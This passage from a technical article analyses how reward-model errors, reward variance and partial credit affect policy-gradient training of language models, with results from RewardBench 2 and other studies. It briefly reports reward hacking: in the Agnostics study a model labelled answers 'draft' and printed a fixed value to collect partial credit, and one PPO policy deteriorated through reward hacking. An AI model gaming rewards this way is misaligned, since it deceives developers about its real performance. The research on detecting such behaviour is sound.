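Changing the algorithm can also shorten the stall. The natural policy gradient, which drops the factor $\pi(y)$ from the logit updates, would raise A's probability to 0.9 in 22.5 units of time under the correct reward and 2.6 with the low reward for B, so the error would still help, but far less than with the ordinary gradient. Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, propose a modified policy gradient that takes less computation than the natural one because it only reweights the usual terms. The weight depends on the product of an output's advantage and its surprisal, which is high for outputs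 with low probability under the policy. They prove that, in an idealized limit, the time needed to leave a suboptimal output grows only with the logarithm of the initial probability ratio. Their convergence proofs cover tabular policies, but a neural network trained on MNIST digits also recovered from bad starting points faster with their method than with the ordinary gradient.

### What initial variance leaves out

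The theorem is consistent with the account of Razin and colleagues. When the policy is stuck on B, the reward variance is below 0.01 and the gradient is small, as their bound requires. But the initial variance doesn't predict the stall, since it is 0.82 under the correct reward and 0.19 with the error. The correct reward also has the higher initial variance in the theorem of Shang and colleagues.

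Taking accuracy into account doesn't help, since the correct reward also has perfect accuracy. The covariance between the proxy and ground truth rewards, which is the initial rate of improvement under the natural gradient, is also higher for the correct reward, at 0.82 versus 0.10. It correctly predicts which reward does better in the first few steps, but is wrong about the rest of training. This problem affects any measure computed only from the initial policy's rewards.

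### Bad outputs with middling scores

The beneficial error becomes harmful if the two rewards are swapped. Suppose B is actually as bad as C, with a ground truth reward of −1, but the reward model gives it 0.8. The training runs are the same as before, so the policy takes about 560 units of time with the faulty reward and 13 with the correct one. Shang and colleagues prove this as a corollary of their theorem. The corollary applies when the bad output's proxy reward lies between the initial average and the best output's reward, and the policy produces the bad output more often than the best one.

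This differs from the familiar form of reward hacking, in which a bad output has a higher proxy reward than the best one. If B's reward were 1.2, maximising the reward would lead the policy to B and keep it there. With 0.8, the reward model still ranks A first, and a long enough run ends at A. The two cases would look almost the same to a developer who stops after 100 units, because in both the proxy reward has risen and levelled off and nearly all the answers are bad.

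### When good and middling outputs are similar

So far, raising B's logit has had no direct effect on A's. In a neural network, two outputs can share many features, and an update that changes one's logit then also changes the other's, through the sum in the logit equation. Suppose the feature vectors of A and B have length 1 and an inner product of 0.5. Under the correct reward, A's logit initially rises at a rate of $0.05 + 0.5\times0.40 = 0.25$, five times as fast as before. If the inner product is −0.5, A's logit initially falls at a rate of 0.15.

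Shang and colleagues prove that when the inner product is negative, the exponent in the lower bound rises above 14/13, and for some initial policies the expected reward never exceeds the middling reward, even though some parameters would make the best output almost certain. They also prove that when the inner product is positive and lies between the squared lengths of the two vectors, and the best output's vector is the longer one, the middling output no longer traps the policy. The time is then at most of order $1/\pi_0(y^*)$ even under the correct reward.

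If the middling and best outputs are similar enough, wrongly giving the middling one a low reward can do harm by stopping the policy from ever reaching the best one, because lowering the probability of one also lowers the probability of the other. The conditions for this result are strict and can hold only if the proxy scores the middling output below the bad ones. If it gives them all the same score, the required inner product is larger than the lengths of the two vectors allow.

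These results fit a common intuition about teaching. Rewarding a correct explanation that contains a little jargon should help a policy that can improve it by changing a few words. Rewarding a polished answer to a different question is riskier. Nobody can determine in advance which answers are similar in this way for a large language model, so it is easier to classify a reward error as helpful or harmful after training stalls than before.

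### Partial credit

Developers face a version of this problem when a task has several requirements. They can give partial credit to outputs that meet some of the requirements, or reward only outputs that meet them all. If only fully correct outputs are useful, partial credit is an error of the kind just described, because it gives a middling reward to an output with a low ground truth reward.

Shang and colleagues tested both options by training Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO. They added two instructions from the benchmark IFBench, such as to start the response with a verb, to ordinary prompts and used the same pair for every prompt in a dataset. One reward gave 0.5 for each instruction the response followed. The other gave 1 for following both and 0 otherwise.

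When the model initially followed one instruction much more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, while it could learn both with the all-or-nothing reward. Both rewards usually worked well when the initial success rates were similar.

The tabular equation suggests why. Suppose the policy follows only the easier instruction 60% of the time, both instructions 2% of the time, and neither the rest of the time. If partial credit gives half-correct responses a reward of 0.5 and fully correct ones a reward of 1, the average reward is 0.32. The half-correct responses then have an advantage of 0.18 and the fully correct ones 0.68. But the equation multiplies each advantage by the response's probability, so training pushes the half-correct responses up about eight times as strongly.

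Under GRPO, the damage from partial credit must happen while the model is still learning the easier instruction. Once every sampled response follows that instruction, the rewards are 0.5 and 1 under partial credit and 0 and 1 under the all-or-nothing reward, and normalisation turns both pairs into the same advantages. If 2% of responses are fully correct, about 85% of groups of eight contain no fully correct response. Under the all-or-nothing reward, these groups have zero variance, so they waste computation but don't change the policy. Under partial credit, most of them push the policy towards responses that follow only the easier instruction.

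Unequal initial success rates don't always cause trouble. Shang and colleagues also found that, with partial credit, the model quickly learned both instructions in some pairs with very unequal rates, including some where the all-or-nothing reward failed. This may be because the model can follow one instruction without making the other harder, so half-correct responses don't compete with fully correct ones.

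Partial credit can also reward work that makes no progress. *Agnostics* (2025), which trains models to program in less common languages, tested Qwen3-4B with a reward of 0.2 for Lua programs that ran without errors but gave wrong answers. The model often learned to label its answer a "draft" and write a program that ignored the problem and printed a fixed value such as "0". It solved fewer Lua problems than a version trained on Fortran.

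### Partial credit first, full marks later

A model can learn from an all-or-nothing reward only if it sometimes succeeds. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) studied a case where it never did. They wrote puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 game about sorting robots by the coloured tape they carry, and asked Qwen3-4B to solve them in a programming language invented for the study. In one family of puzzles, the program had to accept exactly the tapes that contained a given colour pattern. The model failed all of these puzzles, even with 128 attempts at each.

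Training stalled when the model was rewarded only for passing every test. Rewarding the share of tests passed helped at first, but progress stopped after about 100 steps, with fewer than 0.01% of programs fully correct. The researchers succeeded by training first on partial credit and then switching to the all-or-nothing reward. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of programs passed every test. Then the success rate rose abruptly, and the final model solved nearly all the test puzzles.

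Training under partial credit may have plateaued because the policy settled on programs that pass only some of the tests. The warm-up still helped because it enabled the policy to sample complete solutions. Each step used 768 programs (16 for each of 48 puzzles), so even a 0.1% success rate would produce at least one correct program in about half of the steps. The all-or-nothing reward could then reinforce those programs without rewarding partial solutions. A short warm-up also made training faster and smoother when the model already succeeded occasionally, so partial credit can help even when the all-or-nothing reward would eventually work on its own.

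The recipe failed on a harder family of puzzles. Partial credit slightly raised the share of tests passed, but the model never wrote a fully correct program, so switching rewards would have given it nothing to learn from. For the first family, training on easier puzzles could replace the warm-up, but only if they were of the right kind. Pattern-matching puzzles prepared the model well, while equally difficult puzzles about comparing numbers did not. Prakash and Buvanesh found the same with their graphs.

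Another approach is to design partial credit that doesn't change the goal. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) describes a reward for each segment of a solution, based on how far the segment advances along a reference solution. A policy that reaches a later point also gets full credit for earlier points that it no longer needs. With this rule, the same policies maximise both the partial rewards and the reward for a correct final answer. That removes the incentive to stop at a partial solution, but it doesn't guarantee fast training. In the main theorem of Shang and colleagues, the reward that makes training slow is the ground truth, which has the right optimum.

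## Judging and building reward models for the policy they will train

Studies from 2024 gave developers reason to doubt that the top reward model on a leaderboard is the best choice for every policy. Later work shows that a good benchmark predicts best-of-N results well, but that results after policy gradient training also depend on the policy being trained.

### RewardBench 2

Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2 to be harder than the original and closer to real use. It has 1,865 prompts in six domains, and about 70% of them are previously unreleased questions that people had typed to chatbots. In five domains the reward model must give the highest score to the one good answer out of four, so random guessing is right 25% of the time. Leading reward models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original.

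The sixth domain, Ties, takes the size of score gaps into account. A prompt such as "Name a color of the rainbow" has several right answers, and part of the domain's score depends on whether the gap between right and wrong answers exceeds the spread among the right ones. This compares gaps only with one another, so dividing all of a reward model's scores by 50 would not change the result.

RewardBench 2 tested whether its scores predict best-of-N results by generating 16 answers per prompt with Tülu 3 8B SFT and using each of 113 reward models to choose among them. Average results on seven tasks had a correlation of 0.87 with the benchmark scores. The paper also tried stronger models as generators, but too many of their answers were correct for the choice to matter much. The high correlation therefore applies to a policy whose outputs clearly differ in quality.

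The team then trained the same policy with PPO, using 17 reward models. The untrained policy averaged 54.1 on the PPO tasks. (The best-of-16 and PPO averages cover different tasks, so the two columns aren't comparable.)

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 average | PPO average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tülu 3, prompts similar to those in PPO | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
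| Built on Tülu 3, different prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Built on Tülu 3, deliberately bad (flipped labels) | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

Across all 17 reward models, the correlation between RewardBench 2 scores and PPO results is 0.72. Without the three deliberately bad models, it is −0.72. The benchmark can identify a terrible reward model, but among the other 14, reward models with higher scores tended to produce worse policies.

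Malik and colleagues attribute this to lineage, meaning whether the reward model and the policy descend from the same model. Their definition is narrow, since Tülu 3 and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct share a base model and differ only in later training. Only three reward models are mismatched, but the gap of about four points is large compared with the differences among the nine matched ones.

The Llama-based reward models were the best of the 17 at choosing among 16 answers from this policy, so poor ranking of its initial outputs probably isn't the cause. They may have scored its outputs too close together, or misjudged the new outputs it began to write during PPO. The team didn't measure reward variance, so the results don't distinguish between these explanations. Lowering the KL coefficient from 0.05 to 0.0325 did not close the gap.

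They advise developers to copy the recipe of a top reward model instead of downloading the model, applying the same data and settings to a model from the policy's own lineage. Training an 8-billion-parameter reward model this way took 64 GPU-hours per epoch, compared with 768 for one PPO run.

### Accuracy that forgives harmless errors

Shang and colleagues tried to improve the accuracy measure itself in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*. Their harm-aware accuracy builds on the finding that errors among outputs scoring below the policy's average are usually benign. For a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of prompts $x$, each with a preferred output $y^+$ and one or more worse outputs $y_k^-$,

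$$\mathrm{HAcc} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,\{y_k^-\})\in\mathcal{D}} \mathbb{1}\Big[\max_k r_{\mathrm{RM}}(x,y_k^-) < \max\big\{r_{\mathrm{RM}}(x,y^+),\; \bar V(x)\big\}\Big].$$

Here $\bar V(x)$ is the average reward of ten outputs sampled from the initial policy. Removing it from the formula gives ordinary accuracy.

In another example using the blue-sky prompt, a policy writes the best answer A 60% of the time, and B (correct but full of jargon) and C (wrong) 20% of the time each. A reward model gives A 0.9, B 0.1 and C 0.2, so the average reward is 0.6. Scoring C above B is an error under ordinary accuracy but not under harm-aware accuracy, because C's 0.2 is below the average. Training will make both B and C less likely, whichever scores higher.

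The formula can also fail to penalize a serious error. Suppose the reward model swaps the scores of A and B. The average reward falls to 0.28, and C still scores above A. Harm-aware accuracy counts the pair of A and C as correct because 0.2 is below 0.28, but training now makes the best answer less likely. The measure would penalize this mistake only if the dataset also contained the pair of A and B.

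Shang and colleagues tested the measure with four policies and 13 reward models. They trained each combination three times with RLOO on about 10,000 prompts, using ArmoRM as the ground truth. They measured accuracy on 500 of the training prompts. The table gives the rank correlation, calculated from their rounded results, between each measure and the gain in ground truth reward. It also gives the regret, which is the share of the best available gain that a developer would lose by choosing the reward model that scores highest on that measure.

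| Policy | Correlation, accuracy | Correlation, harm-aware | Regret, accuracy | Regret, harm-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.14 | 0.29 | 26% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.11 | 0.39 | 18% | 0% |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.21 | −0.19 | 16% | 22% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.34 | 0.34 | 3% | 3% |

Harm-aware accuracy clearly predicted better for the two Llama policies. It made almost no difference for OLMo and none for Qwen, where the two measures were identical for ten of the 13 reward models. Even the highest correlation, 0.39, is weak evidence, because with 13 reward models a 95% interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.8. Giving more weight to pairs that the policy was likely to write did not consistently help.

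A reward model's effectiveness can depend heavily on the policy it trains. A small InternLM2 reward model was the best of the 13 for OLMo and the worst for each of the other three policies. Training Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with it lowered the ground truth reward so much that a GPT judge preferred the trained policy to the initial one in only 0.9% of comparisons. Yet the reward model's ordinary accuracy was 83%, sixth of the 13, and its harm-aware accuracy for that policy was 85%.

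These results also don't always support the advice about lineage. For the Qwen policy, four reward models built on Qwen3 produced gains between 2.200 and 2.214, while one built on Llama produced the largest gain, 2.257. Malik and colleagues measured benchmark scores instead of a simulated ground truth reward, which may explain part of the disagreement.

The comparison did not include reward variance, but the results for RM-Gemma-2B suggest it might have helped. This model had the lowest ordinary accuracy of the 13, but it produced the second- or third-largest gain for three of the four policies. For the fourth, the Qwen policy, it was the second-worst. Razin and colleagues had found that RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance of their four public reward models for both Llama policies.

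### A check for one policy

A developer can measure reward variance and accuracy for the policy they plan to train before starting a full run. The steps below come from separate studies, so it is still unclear how well they work in sequence.

A good first step is to sample ten outputs from the initial policy for each of 500 training prompts and score all 5,000 with every candidate reward model. Each run by Shang and colleagues generated about 78,000 outputs, so this shared sample requires about 6% as many as one run.

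The next step is to put the scores on a common scale and compute the reward variance for each prompt. The average variance may not reveal that a reward model, like Squeezed, separates outputs on only half the prompts, so it also helps to count the prompts whose spread is, say, less than a tenth of the reward model's median spread. Adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores doesn't change this count. Low variance suggests that training will start slowly and, with a KL penalty, that the final gain will be small. High variance means that the scores differ, though not necessarily for good reasons.

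To measure on-policy accuracy, people or a stronger judge must label which output is better in each pair sampled from the policy. This is probably the most expensive measurement if people do the labelling. With 500 pairs and an accuracy of 75%, the margin of error is about plus or minus four points. The 13 reward models in the test above spanned less than nine points in accuracy, so 500 labels would be enough to distinguish the best from the worst, but not models with similar accuracy.

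The same labels allow a combined measure, the average score gap, with each gap counted as positive if the reward model agrees with the label and negative if it disagrees. If a reward model orders 75% of pairs correctly with an average gap of 1, and the rest wrongly with an average gap of 0.6, the result is $0.75 \times 1 - 0.25 \times 0.6 = 0.6$. This resembles the covariance that sets the initial rate of improvement under the natural policy gradient, except that it treats every true difference in quality as equally large. It is a plausible way to rank candidate reward models, but it describes only the initial policy.

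Short training trials can reveal problems that develop later. Based on the GPU time Malik and colleagues reported, training with three candidates and two random seeds each, at 5% of the full length per trial, would take about 230 GPU-hours, less than a third of one full run. Using more than one seed helps because runs can differ widely. When Shang and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with the InternLM2 reward model on another dataset, the change in ground truth reward averaged −0.69, with a standard deviation of 0.92 over three runs.

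An independent judge should score the trial policies to catch reward hacking. It also helps to track reward variance during the trial. If the variance collapses while the judge's scores are still mediocre, the policy may be converging on mediocre answers. A short trial favours reward models that produce quick early gains, and it can miss later stalls and reward hacking.

### Wider margins

Developers can also change how they train the reward model. On-policy preference pairs are the option with the most direct evidence, since Razin and colleagues measured their effect on reward variance and found that it depended on the policy. They have also proposed training for larger margins. One way to do this is to require a margin $m$ between the scores in each pair:

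$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)-m\big).$$

How much a margin widens the reward gap between two outputs depends on how much people disagree about which is better. If 5% of people would choose the other output, the ideal gap rises from 2.9 without a margin to 3.9 with a margin of 1. With 30% disagreement, it rises from 0.85 to 1.43. If people are evenly split, it stays at zero. A margin widens the gap by a larger percentage for weak preferences than for strong ones. But it acts only on the training pairs, which may not closely resemble the policy's outputs.

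Some indirect evidence suggests caution about wide score gaps. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, used data in which several people had judged each pair of outputs. They trained one reward model on the share of people who chose each output and another on the majority choice alone. The majority-label model produced wider score gaps because a 3–2 vote gets the same label as a unanimous one, which shows that wide gaps can reflect false confidence. The two models did about equally well in best-of-N, but under PPO the policy trained with the majority-label model soon deteriorated through reward hacking. This isn't a clean test of margins, since the labels also differed, and the comparison doesn't include reward variance under the policy.

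### "Variance-aware" reward models

The title of that paper refers to a different variance. Fang and colleagues study Gaussian reward models, which estimate two numbers for each output: a mean score $r$ and a standard deviation $s$ that expresses disagreement or uncertainty about that score. The chance that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is then

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)}{\sqrt{s(x,y_1)^2+s(x,y_2)^2}}\right),$$

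where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The variance $s^2$ belongs to a single output. Reward variance, by contrast, measures how much $r$ differs across the outputs that a policy writes. If a policy writes only two jokes, both with a mean score of 0.5 and both loved by some people and hated by others, $s^2$ is high but the reward variance is zero. If everyone agrees that one joke deserves 1 and the other −1, $s^2$ is zero, but the reward variance is 1 when the policy writes each half the time.

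The two quantities do interact. Multiplying every $r$ and every $s$ by the same positive number leaves all the preference probabilities unchanged, so comparisons alone can't determine the scale of $r$. The reward variance of a Gaussian reward model is therefore arbitrary until something else fixes that scale. Fang and colleagues fix it with two quality thresholds, or anchors. If an answer has an 84% chance of clearing a threshold at 0 and a 50% chance of clearing one at 1, then $r$ must be 1 and $s$ must be about 1.

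The anchors raised the RewardBench accuracy of reward models trained on MultiPref from 73% to between 78% and 82%, and PPO training remained stable. The anchor labels came from a strong reward model or from large language models, so part of the improvement may come from this extra supervision. Subtracting a multiple of $s$ from the mean score also led to better choices in best-of-N. These results do not show that the method increases reward variance across a policy's outputs.

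### Ensembles

Averaging several reward models can lower reward variance without slowing useful learning. Suppose each model's score is the ground truth reward, with a variance of 0.3 across the policy's outputs, plus independent normal noise with the same variance. One model has a reward variance of 0.6 and an accuracy of 75%. Averaging four models removes only noise, which lowers the variance to 0.375 and raises the accuracy to 85%. The average's covariance with the ground truth is still 0.3, so under the natural policy gradient the ground truth reward would initially rise just as fast.

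An ensemble can also supply reward variance that a single member lacks. Averaging the English and Spanish reward models from the earlier example gives a good answer in either language a reward of 0 and a wrong answer −1. For a policy that writes good English answers half the time, the reward variance is 0.25, compared with 1 under the English model and 0.0004 under the Spanish one. A policy that knows Spanish also gets 0.25 from the ensemble. The ensemble is therefore a workable compromise when a developer doesn't know which reward model suits which policy. These figures are for idealized cases. Researchers have mainly promoted ensembles as a defence against reward hacking, so their effect on reward variance in real training still needs to be tested.

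### Adapting prompts and rubrics

When a policy's outputs are all equally good, making the prompt harder can help more than improving the reward model. Kim, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Tutor*, trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO to follow instructions. A larger model, Qwen3-8B, scored each output from 0 to 100 on a rubric, a list of weighted criteria written for that prompt. Before each epoch, the larger model also acted as a tutor by comparing two of the policy's outputs for each prompt. If it couldn't tell which was better, it added one requirement to the prompt and matching criteria to the rubric.

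In one example, the task was to write a friendly email to an employee about sick leave, and all the sampled outputs scored 100. After the tutor added a requirement to name the relevant company policy, some outputs failed to meet it, and scores on the original criteria alone had a standard deviation of 14.9.

Kim and colleagues also measured the spread of scores across the training prompts. On prompts where the tutor found no difference between two outputs, the average score over eight outputs was 91 and the standard deviation was 6.2. On the other prompts, the average was 78 and the standard deviation was 10.0. After the tutor added requirements, scores on the original criteria became lower and more spread out. This is direct evidence that adapting prompts can raise reward variance.

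Under GRPO, a wider spread doesn't by itself produce larger updates, but it can make them more reliable. If the judge's own inconsistency has a standard deviation of 5 points, real differences account for only about a third of the variance when the total standard deviation is 6.2, but three quarters when it is 10.0.

The table shows the policy's average score over five measures from three instruction-following benchmarks.

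| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 49.1 |
| Fixed prompts and rubrics | 50.5 |
| Prompts made harder without regard to the policy | 50.2 |
| Fixed prompts, rubrics adapted to the policy | 51.0 |
| Prompts and rubrics adapted by the tutor | 52.0 |

The adapted rubrics added criteria aimed at the policy's current weaknesses. They helped less than adapted prompts, judging by benchmark scores rather than measured reward variance. Changing the rubric can separate outputs only if they already differ in some way that matters. Deleting a criterion on which all outputs score the same has no effect under GRPO, because it only shifts and rescales the group's scores.

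The gains are modest, and the published error bars cover repeated evaluations, not repeated training runs. The benchmarks consist of prompts with many requirements, which suits this method. But practice with longer lists of requirements can't fully explain the gains, because adding a requirement to every prompt worked worse than adding requirements selectively.

Kim and colleagues also tried choosing prompts by reward variance, adding a requirement whenever the standard deviation of the scores fell below 3 points. This averaged 42.5 across the three benchmarks, compared with 43.2 for the tutor's comparisons and 42.8 for choosing prompts at random. One likely reason is that scores also bunch together when every output is bad, and adding a requirement then makes an overly hard prompt harder. The tutor avoids this by also checking that the two outputs have no meaningful weaknesses.
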